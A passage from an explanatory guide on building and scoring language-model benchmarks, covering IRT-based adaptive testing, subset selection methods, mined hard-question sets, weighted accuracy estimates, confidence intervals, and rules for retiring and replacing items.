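Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the loop to six benchmarks, including MMLU. They calibrated each benchmark separately with the two-parameter model, using the published answers of 102 language models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training. Ability changes a great deal during training, and evaluators need frequent tests that take little compute.

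The study compares three methods, which separates the effect of IRT scoring from that of adaptive selection. It measures validity by rank distance, the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that test the same skill. Fluctuation is the sum of all the ups and downs in a model's score during training, divided by the score's overall change. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
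|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, scored by IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, scored by IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, IRT scoring accounts for nearly all of the improvement in validity, and adaptive selection accounts for all of the reduction in fluctuation. On MMLU, the adaptive method did better than random selection on both measures with one-fiftieth of the items. A fixed 100-item set from tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that also uses IRT, can't be adjusted as a model improves. Its scores fluctuated more than those from random items (30.5 versus 19.8), while fluctuation on the adaptive test was 6.1.

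Hofmann and colleagues also found that results from 50 adaptive items fluctuated less (6.5) than accuracy on the full benchmarks (23.8). That comparison probably overstates the adaptive test's advantage. Accuracy on the full benchmarks fluctuated more than accuracy on 500 random items, which sampling noise can't explain. The measure of fluctuation divides by the model's overall change, so a training run in which accuracy barely changes can produce a huge value.

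The number of items needed also varied within a single training run. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, a stopping rule based on the standard error ended the test after about 20 items early in one model's training and after more than 80 midway through. A fixed-length test would have used more items than necessary early on or measured the model imprecisely midway through.

### A boundary that belongs to one model

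An adaptive test can only choose from the items in its bank. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which generates new items when the bank has none at the right difficulty. They define a model's boundary as the items it passes about half the time.

They built four banks, covering refusal of harmful requests, needless refusal of harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resistance to agreeing with a user's false claims. Each bank started with 500 candidate items, and nine models attempted each item 40 times. They kept an item if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 items per bank. They then used a simple IRT model, in which all items have equal discrimination, to place the items and the nine models on one scale.

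A new model first takes an ordinary adaptive test. If its ability is outside the range of the nine calibration models, a search program writes new items by combining simple requests with features that make them harder. It favours combinations that earn a high reward,

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the new model's pass rate. The nine calibration models then answer the new items too, which puts them on the existing scale.

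Wang, Yu and Zhang tested this on five models from other families. Of the 20 combinations of model and bank, 7 were out of range, so new items are often needed. Depending on the bank, estimates from the short test differed from full-bank estimates by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 when in range and 0.09 to 0.74 when out of range. The new items helped in only some cases. On harmful requests, the gap between the short and full tests fell from 1.31 to 0.16 for Falcon-H1R-7B but stayed at about 0.55 for phi-4.

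A hard-boundary question separates general models from domain models, so it is usually far from the boundary of any one model. Suppose every general model passes the antivenom question 10% of the time and every domain model passes it 90% of the time. Its reward is then 0.2 out of 1 for both groups, and it would not enter the bank because no model's pass rate is between 20% and 80%. The methanol question, which the general models pass 40% of the time, has a reward of 0.8 for them and would enter.

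The two methods have different purposes, so the best items for one are unsuitable for the other. Items that a model passes about half the time help to locate that model on a scale, while items that general models fail and domain models answer show a difference in ability between the two groups. An item that a general model passes half the time may not reveal specialist knowledge, because the domain models may fail it too.

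### When adaptive selection helps most

Adaptive selection should help most when a few items are much more informative than the rest. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested this on six safety benchmarks. They measured variation in item discrimination as its standard deviation divided by its mean. They also counted how many adaptively selected items it took to rank ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (a rank correlation of at least 0.90).

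| Benchmark | Items in full | Variation in discrimination | Adaptive items needed | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 0.93 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
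| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

AIR-Bench fits the theory well. Its items vary a lot in discrimination, and six chosen adaptively measure as well as many more chosen at random. But SimpleSafety has the least variation and gains almost as much, while WMDP-Bio has the most and gains little. Spagliardi and colleagues call variation in discrimination a rule of thumb and acknowledge that it misses other factors, which may include the number of calibration models. SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio had only 19 each, too few to estimate the discrimination of thousands of items well.

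The medical exam bank is consistent with the theory. Its items have similar difficulties, and their discrimination varies by only 0.08 on the same measure, so the adaptive test had few meaningfully different items to choose from. That may be why the adaptive test needed only about a third fewer items than random selection.

An agreement of 0.90 is also a modest target, because a short test could swap first place with second, third with fourth and so on through all ten models and still reach 0.94. Six items may be enough to sort models into rough groups, but a builder who needs to separate models with similar scores will need many more.

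### What adaptive tests inherit

A single model's errors affect an adaptive test less than a mined set. In the earlier example, two equally good general models scored 0% and 50% on items that the first one had failed. An adaptive test drawing on the whole pool should give them similar scores, because the pool still contains the items that the first model gets right, and neither model's failures determine which items are in it. If a hundred models calibrated the bank, any one of them has little effect on an item's estimated difficulty.

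Wang, Yu and Zhang checked this with their much smaller panel by leaving out each of the nine models in turn and recalibrating. The omitted model's estimated ability changed by at most 0.08. Individual items shifted more, one in twenty by at least 0.34 to 0.52, depending on the bank. But the items had already been chosen using all nine models, and the check didn't repeat that selection. As with M-GATE, it may therefore understate how much one model matters.

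The protection disappears if the bank is itself a mined set, because a model that failed every item in the bank gets a low score whichever items the test picks. A short test also gives each item more weight, so one leaked question affects the score far more among 37 questions than among 2,815.

If no calibration model solved an item, its estimated difficulty is little more than a guess. Hofmann and colleagues note that a new model better than all the calibration models will quickly reach these items, and the test then can't measure how hard each one is. They recommend regular recalibration. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, warns that methods based on past answers lose much of their advantage when new models are much stronger. Random sampling can then be about as good.

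Adaptive tests can avoid many items with wrong answer keys, because such items often have low discrimination and so provide little information. In the Fluid Benchmarking study, an adaptive 100-item MMLU test contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 when items were selected at random. This result may not hold for models stronger than those the study tested. An adaptive test would give them the hardest items, where wrong keys are concentrated. If every calibration model failed an item because its key was wrong, the item would look the same as one that is truly difficult.

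Most adaptive tests assume that a single ability orders all models. When Hofmann and colleagues tried using one scale for all six benchmarks, it hid a decline in the model Amber's truthfulness during training. Amber's estimated ability on the truthfulness test rose instead, because the scale gave most weight to items that followed the general trend.

For the same reason, an adaptive test will almost never select a question that only weaker domain models can answer. On the medical exam scale, MedGemma 27B ranks 28th of 38 models and answered 67.3% of the full bank correctly. The top model, o1, missed about 260 questions, and the scale doesn't show how many of those MedGemma answered correctly.

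### Comparing ways to choose a subset

An evaluator who wants every model to answer the same items can use the information behind an adaptive test to choose a fixed subset. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, introduce such a method, BSDProbe, and compare it with several others. It works as follows:

1. Put six models in order from weakest to strongest on the benchmark.
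2. Have each model answer every item 20 times.
3. Fit a curve to each item's pass rates that can rise or stay level along this order, but can't fall.
4. Remove items on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain.
5. From the rest, favour items whose pass rate rises sharply and ends high, with the rises spread across the order of models.

Step 4 is also a good way to find wrong keys. One arithmetic question asks how many reports Vince staples between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. if he staples 30 every 15 minutes. The correct answer is 1,800, but the key is 360, which would be right if he stopped at 11 a.m. Qwen3-1.7B gave 360 in 19 of 20 attempts, while the three largest models always gave 1,800 and scored zero.

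Hu and colleagues compared five ways of choosing 100-item subsets from six benchmarks: random choice, tinyBenchmarks, Anchor Points (which picks representative items from groups that models answer with similar confidence), a Bayesian method, and PSN-IRT, the neural network that estimated four values per item from 12 models. They measured how far apart each subset spread the scores of neighbouring models, relative to the full benchmark, where 1 means the same spread.

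When the same six Qwen3 models were used to select the items and then tested on them, BSDProbe's spread was on average 17.9% larger than that of the best rival on each benchmark. It led on five benchmarks and tied with tinyBenchmarks on the sixth. But this design has the same overlap problem as any benchmark that scores the models used to select its items. When the items were selected using a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models instead, the spread among the Qwen3 models fell from 6.06 to 3.28 on PopQA and from 1.68 to 1.04 on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. No method led in every comparison. When other models were tested, the Bayesian method did better on both mathematics benchmarks, and PSN-IRT led on PopQA in one comparison.

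The ranking also transferred less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its agreement with the full benchmark (Kendall's τ) was perfect when the Qwen3 models chose the items, but fell to 0.753 when the Qwen2.5 models chose them and to 0.720 with the mixed group. Six models form 15 pairs, so either drop means that about 2 pairs switched order.

Those changes may not be serious errors. On the full benchmark, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are only 0.14 points apart, and the 14B and 32B models only 0.02, so a 100-item subset can't be expected to order them correctly. The perfect agreement is more suspicious, because BSDProbe had removed items that clearly contradicted the order it was then tested on.

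Whether step 4 keeps hard-boundary questions depends on how the builder ranks the models. If the builder ranks them by general ability and the domain models are weaker, step 4 removes both the antivenom question and the stapling question. Ranking the models by their scores on a random sample of toxicology items would keep the antivenom question, but nobody seems to have tried this with general and domain models.

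### Choosing between the methods

The number of items doesn't fully determine how much work an adaptive test takes. Hu and colleagues needed 200 to 250 hours of computing, mainly on one data-centre GPU, and presumably most of that was to collect repeated answers. An adaptive test also needs a calibrated item bank, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that one may not exist for a new benchmark. Each item is chosen after the previous answer comes in, whereas a fixed test's questions can all be sent at once. Ling and colleagues add that different models get different items, so an evaluator needs to keep a full log to make the results reproducible. For a single round of testing, Spagliardi and colleagues suggest running the whole benchmark.

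| | Mining | IRT selection | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | Which items do domain models answer and general models miss? | Which fixed set of items best separates models? | How able is this model, to a chosen precision? |
| **Models needed** | At least three independent models in each group, and others held back for evaluation | Preferably hundreds, or a few dozen for simple correlations | The same as IRT selection for calibration, then any one model |
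| **Items needed** | Often more than 10,000 candidates for a set of 300 | A pool that covers the models' whole range of ability | A calibrated bank of hundreds or thousands, with often 20 to 150 items per test |
| **Main cost** | Repeated answers to a large pool, then expert review | Answers from many calibration models | Calibration, recalibration and waiting between items |
| **Main bias** | Errors peculiar to the selection models | Loss of items that contradict the overall order of models | The same loss, plus heavy reliance on a few items |
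| **Suitable use** | Finding specialist knowledge that general models lack | A public ranking on identical items | Frequent tests of many models or versions |

A poison information centre whose staff use a general chatbot should mine for questions that the chatbot fails and a medical model answers correctly. The centre needs to know which questions the chatbot is likely to get wrong, such as a child's dose of antivenom, and it can't learn that from an overall toxicology score. It can also send those questions to the medical model.

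IRT selection is better for an organisation that runs a public ranking of legal models and already has several hundred models' answers to 5,000 exam questions. The organisation can publish the 300 questions that best separate the models and give every new entrant the same test. If the ranking includes both general and legal models, the organisation should estimate ability from legal questions alone, so that it doesn't discard questions that only legal models can answer.

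A company that retrains a medical model every week needs to know quickly whether the latest version has got worse, and it can't run thousands of questions each time. With access to a confidential exam bank like the one in China, it could use an adaptive test to measure each version in a few minutes. It should still run the full bank before a release, because a short test could easily miss a decline that is small or limited to one topic.

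## Scoring, reporting and renewing the benchmark

Suppose the poison information centre selects 60 hard-boundary questions from a pool of 1,000, and a chatbot that was not used to select them answers 18 correctly. Its 30% score measures its accuracy on questions of this kind, not on toxicology in general.

### Estimating accuracy across the pool

To estimate the chatbot's accuracy on the whole pool, the centre can add a random sample. Suppose it draws 100 of the other 940 questions and the chatbot gets 85 right. Each of those 100 questions represents 9.4 questions in the pool, while each mined question represents only itself:

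(18 × 1 + 85 × 9.4) / 1,000 = 81.7%.

Without the weights, the result would be 103 out of 160, or 64.4%. That is too low because mined questions make up 38% of the questions asked but only 6% of the pool.

An item's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection. This gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator,

estimated accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (score on item i / πᵢ),

where N is the size of the pool, πᵢ is item i's chance of selection, and the sum runs over the selected items. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that such an estimate is right on average if the evaluator divides the pool into groups and draws at least one item at random from each. One item per group would give a very imprecise estimate, however. Even with 100 ordinary questions, the centre's 95% interval runs from about 75% to 88%.

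Weighting can't make up for leaving out questions that had no chance of being selected. If the centre keeps only the 60 mined questions, it has no answers to represent the other 940, so the chatbot's accuracy on the whole pool could be anywhere from 1.8% to 95.8%.

Collecting more questions in the same skewed way doesn't remove the error in the score. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this with conversations in which people had rated chatbots' responses. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then averaged the ratings without weights. The error persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

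The selection models' stored answers can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the general selection models average 80% on the whole pool and 77% on a random sample of it, and the new chatbot scores 82% on that sample. Adding the chatbot's 5-point lead on the sample to the selection models' 80% gives it an estimated accuracy of 85% on the whole pool. Kawano and colleagues discuss this method under the name prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average even if the selection models' results predict the chatbot's poorly, but it is more precise only if they predict them well.

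*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) applies weighting to a more extreme case, detecting money laundering among about a million simulated bank transfers, of which only 0.12% are illicit. The researchers kept all 1,251 illicit transfers and sampled 2,502 legitimate ones, including the 363 that earlier models had found most suspicious. A program that flags every transfer gets an F1 of 50.0% on this subset but 0.246% on the full test. Seven language models scored between 40.7% and 50.6% without weights. With weights, they scored between 0.230% and 0.253%, about the same as flagging everything.

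The weighted estimates can still be very uncertain. Outside the most suspicious group, each legitimate transfer in the sample represents about 470 others on average, so one false alarm counts as hundreds. When Nitarach and colleagues tested the method on conventional classifiers, the typical error in F1 was at most 2.6 points, but the intervals averaged 27 to 55 points wide. A benchmark builder who samples too few ordinary questions will have the same problem.

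All these estimates apply only to the question pool. If the pool consists of old exam questions, the estimates don't show how well a model answers calls to a poison centre.

### What the hardest items can hide

Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, tested models on 9,733 multiple-choice questions in both languages. The questions came from an existing collection whose authors marked a question as hard if fewer than half of the models they tested answered it correctly. Of the 9,733 questions, 840 had passed this one-sided filter.

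| | 840 hard questions | Other 8,893 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, average in English | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Open models, average in Swedish | 26.8% | 65.3% |
| MedGemma 27B in English | 21.3% | 68.6% |
| Small model in Swedish, before training | 21.3% | 23.7% |
| Small model in Swedish, after training | 21.9% | 54.8% |

Guessing would give 20.4% on the hard questions. The training more than doubled the small model's accuracy on the other questions, but an evaluator who used only the hard ones would conclude that it had almost no effect. The open models' average advantage in English also shrinks on the hard questions, from 4.8 points to 1.3. Molavi and colleagues point out that selecting hard questions compresses these differences by construction, so a small gap on them is weak evidence that language doesn't matter.

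The compression mainly affects models that score close to guessing. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.3% on the hard questions in English. In Swedish, it scored 8.3 points lower on those questions and 2.1 points lower on the others. Some of that gap may come from Swedish answers the model never finished. MedGemma, by contrast, scores close to guessing on the hard questions, so this subset would be a poor source of hard-boundary questions for it.

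Evaluators can adjust for guessing with

(a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. The adjustment turns the open models' 28.1% into about 10%, which makes it obvious how little room is left for differences. It can't restore differences that the questions fail to measure.

The hard questions differed from the others in length and topic mostly because they came from a different mix of datasets. The hard subset takes at most 100 questions from each of ten datasets, so datasets with long questions make up a larger share of it than of the other questions. The median length was 61 words for hard questions and 27 for the others. When Molavi and colleagues reweighted the other questions to match the hard subset's mix of datasets, their median length rose to 65 words. Their share of epidemiology and research questions also rose, from 6.3% to 11.6%, close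 to the 12.5% in the hard subset. A builder who wants to describe what makes mined questions hard should therefore compare them with unselected questions from the same sources.

### How much a difference can mean

A model's lead on a small benchmark can easily be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set. For a mined set, that larger set is all the questions that would pass the same filter. The standard error of a score p on n right-or-wrong items is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors.

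Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 50%. If the evaluator has only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = 0.70/√n.

If both models answered the same items, the evaluator can compare them item by item. Suppose only A is right on 15% of the items and only B is right on 5%. The standard error is then

√((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / n) ≈ 0.44/√n.

| 95% interval for the 10-point lead | 100 items | 1,000 items |
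|---|---|---|
| From the totals alone | −3.7 to 23.7 points | 5.7 to 14.3 points |
| Paired by item | 1.5 to 18.5 points | 7.3 to 12.7 points |

On the poison centre's 60 questions, even the paired interval would run from about −1 to 21 points. Pairing helps most when the same items are easy or hard for both models. It may help less on a mined set, because the filter removes much of this shared variation in difficulty.

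Related questions widen the confidence interval. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. If a builder writes several questions from the same medical guideline, or by rewriting one original item, the standard error needs to account for that grouping too.

A model's answers also vary between runs. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these comparisons, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several attempts per item reduces it. In one of Miller's examples, four attempts halve the total variance, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The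 evaluator must also average each item's attempts before calculating the interval, because four attempts at each of 300 items do not provide 1,200 independent observations.

Comparing more models produces more leads by chance. Molavi and colleagues' small model beat the much larger GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, by 1.3 points on the Swedish questions, with a paired interval of 0.3 to 2.4 points. Even with nearly 10,000 questions, the lead was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for 12 comparisons.

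None of these intervals allows for wrong answer keys or for the choice of selection models.

### How a mined set ages

A hard-boundary question stops separating general models from domain models once general models learn to answer it. Suppose a set has 300 such questions, and two years later new general models reliably answer 210 of them. If domain models still pass 90% of the set, the gap shrinks from about 80 points to about 20. Questions with wrong answer keys also make up a larger share of the remaining 90 than of the original 300.

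Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found that age and a small number of items predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant. Private benchmarks were saturated about as often as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private. A private benchmark can still become saturated because models can learn the subject even when secrecy prevents them from memorising the answers.

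Akhtar and colleagues' index compares only the top five models, so it can fail to show that a mined set has aged. General models may still differ from one another after the gap between general and domain models has closed, so a builder needs to track that gap separately.

### Measuring ageing with AdvScore

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* proposes AdvScore, which measures whether a set of questions is still easier for people than for models. It fits the two-parameter IRT model to the answers of people and models together, then calculates for each item

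AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

The margin, μ, is a skilled person's chance of success minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means above average for their group. The disagreement, δ, measures how much the chance of success varies among the most skilled people. Such variation may be a sign that the item is ambiguous. The last term, κ, rewards discrimination and equals 1 − exp(−a) when the item's discrimination, a, is positive. A set's score is the average over its items.

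| Set | Questions | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Discrimination (κ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia by expert writers who could see models' answers | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Trivia written to fool a model | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to judge true or false | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge in two steps | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

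The study recalculated the scores as it added newer models, from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe began with the highest score and fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so they now favour models. AdvQA's score fell least, but the team that created it also created AdvScore and paid prizes to the writers whose questions scored highest. The scores may also depend on who answered the questions, since expert trivia teams helped to answer AdvQA, while crowdworkers provided the human answers for Bamboogle. The newest models in the study are from 2024, so even AdvQA may no longer favour people.

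AdvScore is less reliable for individual items. One Bamboogle question asks when the university where plutonium was discovered was founded. About 45% of people and 17% of models answered correctly, yet the question's AdvScore is −0.365. This probably happens because AdvScore places people and models on a single scale of ability. If the skilled models rank above the skilled people on that scale, every item with positive discrimination gets a negative margin, even one that people answer correctly more often. This explanation is more likely than the study's, which treats such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading. The penalty for ambiguity is also mild, removing at most a third of the margin because δ can't exceed 0.5.

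A builder can track a mined set by replacing the people with domain models and calculating the margin as D − G, the domain models' current pass rate minus the general models'. This requires neither the single scale nor new human answers. Experts should still check the items whose margins change most.

### When to retire items

Like the selection thresholds, the rules for retirement should be in place before the builder sees the results they affect. Akhtar and colleagues recommend writing them when designing the benchmark. The following rules would suit a set whose items entered with a general pass rate of at most 0.25:

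- Retire an item as solved when most current general models pass at least six of eight attempts in two successive rounds of testing. A model that passes half the time has a 14% chance of reaching six once but only a 2% chance of doing so twice.
- Withdraw an item immediately if its key is wrong or out of date, and recalculate every model's score without it.
- Stop scoring an item if there is good evidence that its answer has leaked, such as a model completing the question word for word from its opening.
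- Send an item to an expert if current domain models start to fail it. The models may have got worse, or the accepted answer may have changed.

The general models in the first rule should come from several developers, so that retiring items doesn't bias the set against one developer's models. Solved items belong in an archive with all the recorded answers, because a smaller or retrained model may fail them again.

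The whole set can be retired when general models that weren't used to select the questions come reliably close to the domain models. A builder could require, for example, that the entire paired interval for the gap lie below 10 points. Requiring only that the interval include zero would be a poor rule, because a small set can produce an interval that wide even when the gap is large. If the answer keys are sound and the answers haven't leaked, retirement is good news, because general models have learned what the set tested.

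### Replacing items without losing the comparison

Mining a new question set with newer models changes what a score means. Suppose an old model scored 45% on version 1 and a new model scores 30% on version 2. The new model may still be much better, because version 2 contains only questions that stronger general models failed.

Items that appear in both versions of a benchmark, called anchors, let the builder compare models tested on different versions. Suppose the builder carries over 100 items from version 1. If the old model answered 44 of them correctly and the new model answers 68, the new model leads by 24 percentage points on the same questions. With enough anchors and models, the builder can also fit an item response theory (IRT) model to the results from both versions together and put all the scores on one scale.

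The builder has to choose the anchors at random from version 1, including items that current models have solved. If the anchors are only items that current general models fail, a new model similar to them might answer 10 of the 100 and appear worse than the old ones. Anchors also stay in use longest, so they have the most time to leak. If new models improve much more on the anchors than on unpublished items of similar difficulty, the builder should replace the anchors gradually, keeping enough in each version to link it to the next.

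The builder can also run old models on the new set. This works for models whose files the builder has kept, but companies often withdraw older commercial models. A third way to link the sets is to keep the random sample of the pool unchanged, although it will probably become too easy for the best models before the mined set does.

### A checklist for someone else's mined benchmark

| What to look for | Warning sign |
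|---|---|
| The size of the pool, the thresholds, the number of attempts and the exact selection models | The builder says only that the questions are difficult |
| Evidence that the domain models beat the general ones on a random sample before mining | The only evidence of specialist knowledge is the gap on the mined set |
| A requirement that domain models or experts succeed | Questions qualified because models failed them |
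| Separate selection and evaluated models, preferably from different developers | The main ranking includes the selection models |
| Published scores from new runs | The scores come from the attempts that selected the questions |
| Experts who answered without seeing the key | Only models checked the keys |
| The score from always giving the same kind of answer | Most correct answers are "yes", or the longest option |
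| Results from repeating the selection with other models | The ranking depends on one choice of selection models |
| A score on a random sample, or weights based on known chances of selection | The builder presents the mined score as accuracy in the field |
| Scores well above guessing for the models of interest | The builder treats a small gap near guessing as proof that models are equal |
| Paired intervals that allow for related questions and many comparisons | A ranking separates models by a point or two on a few hundred items |
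| A topic mix that matches a syllabus or real use | One or two topics supply most of the questions |
| Recent results from current general models | The newest general model tested is more than a year old |
| Dated versions, written retirement rules and randomly chosen anchors | The builder compares scores from different versions directly |
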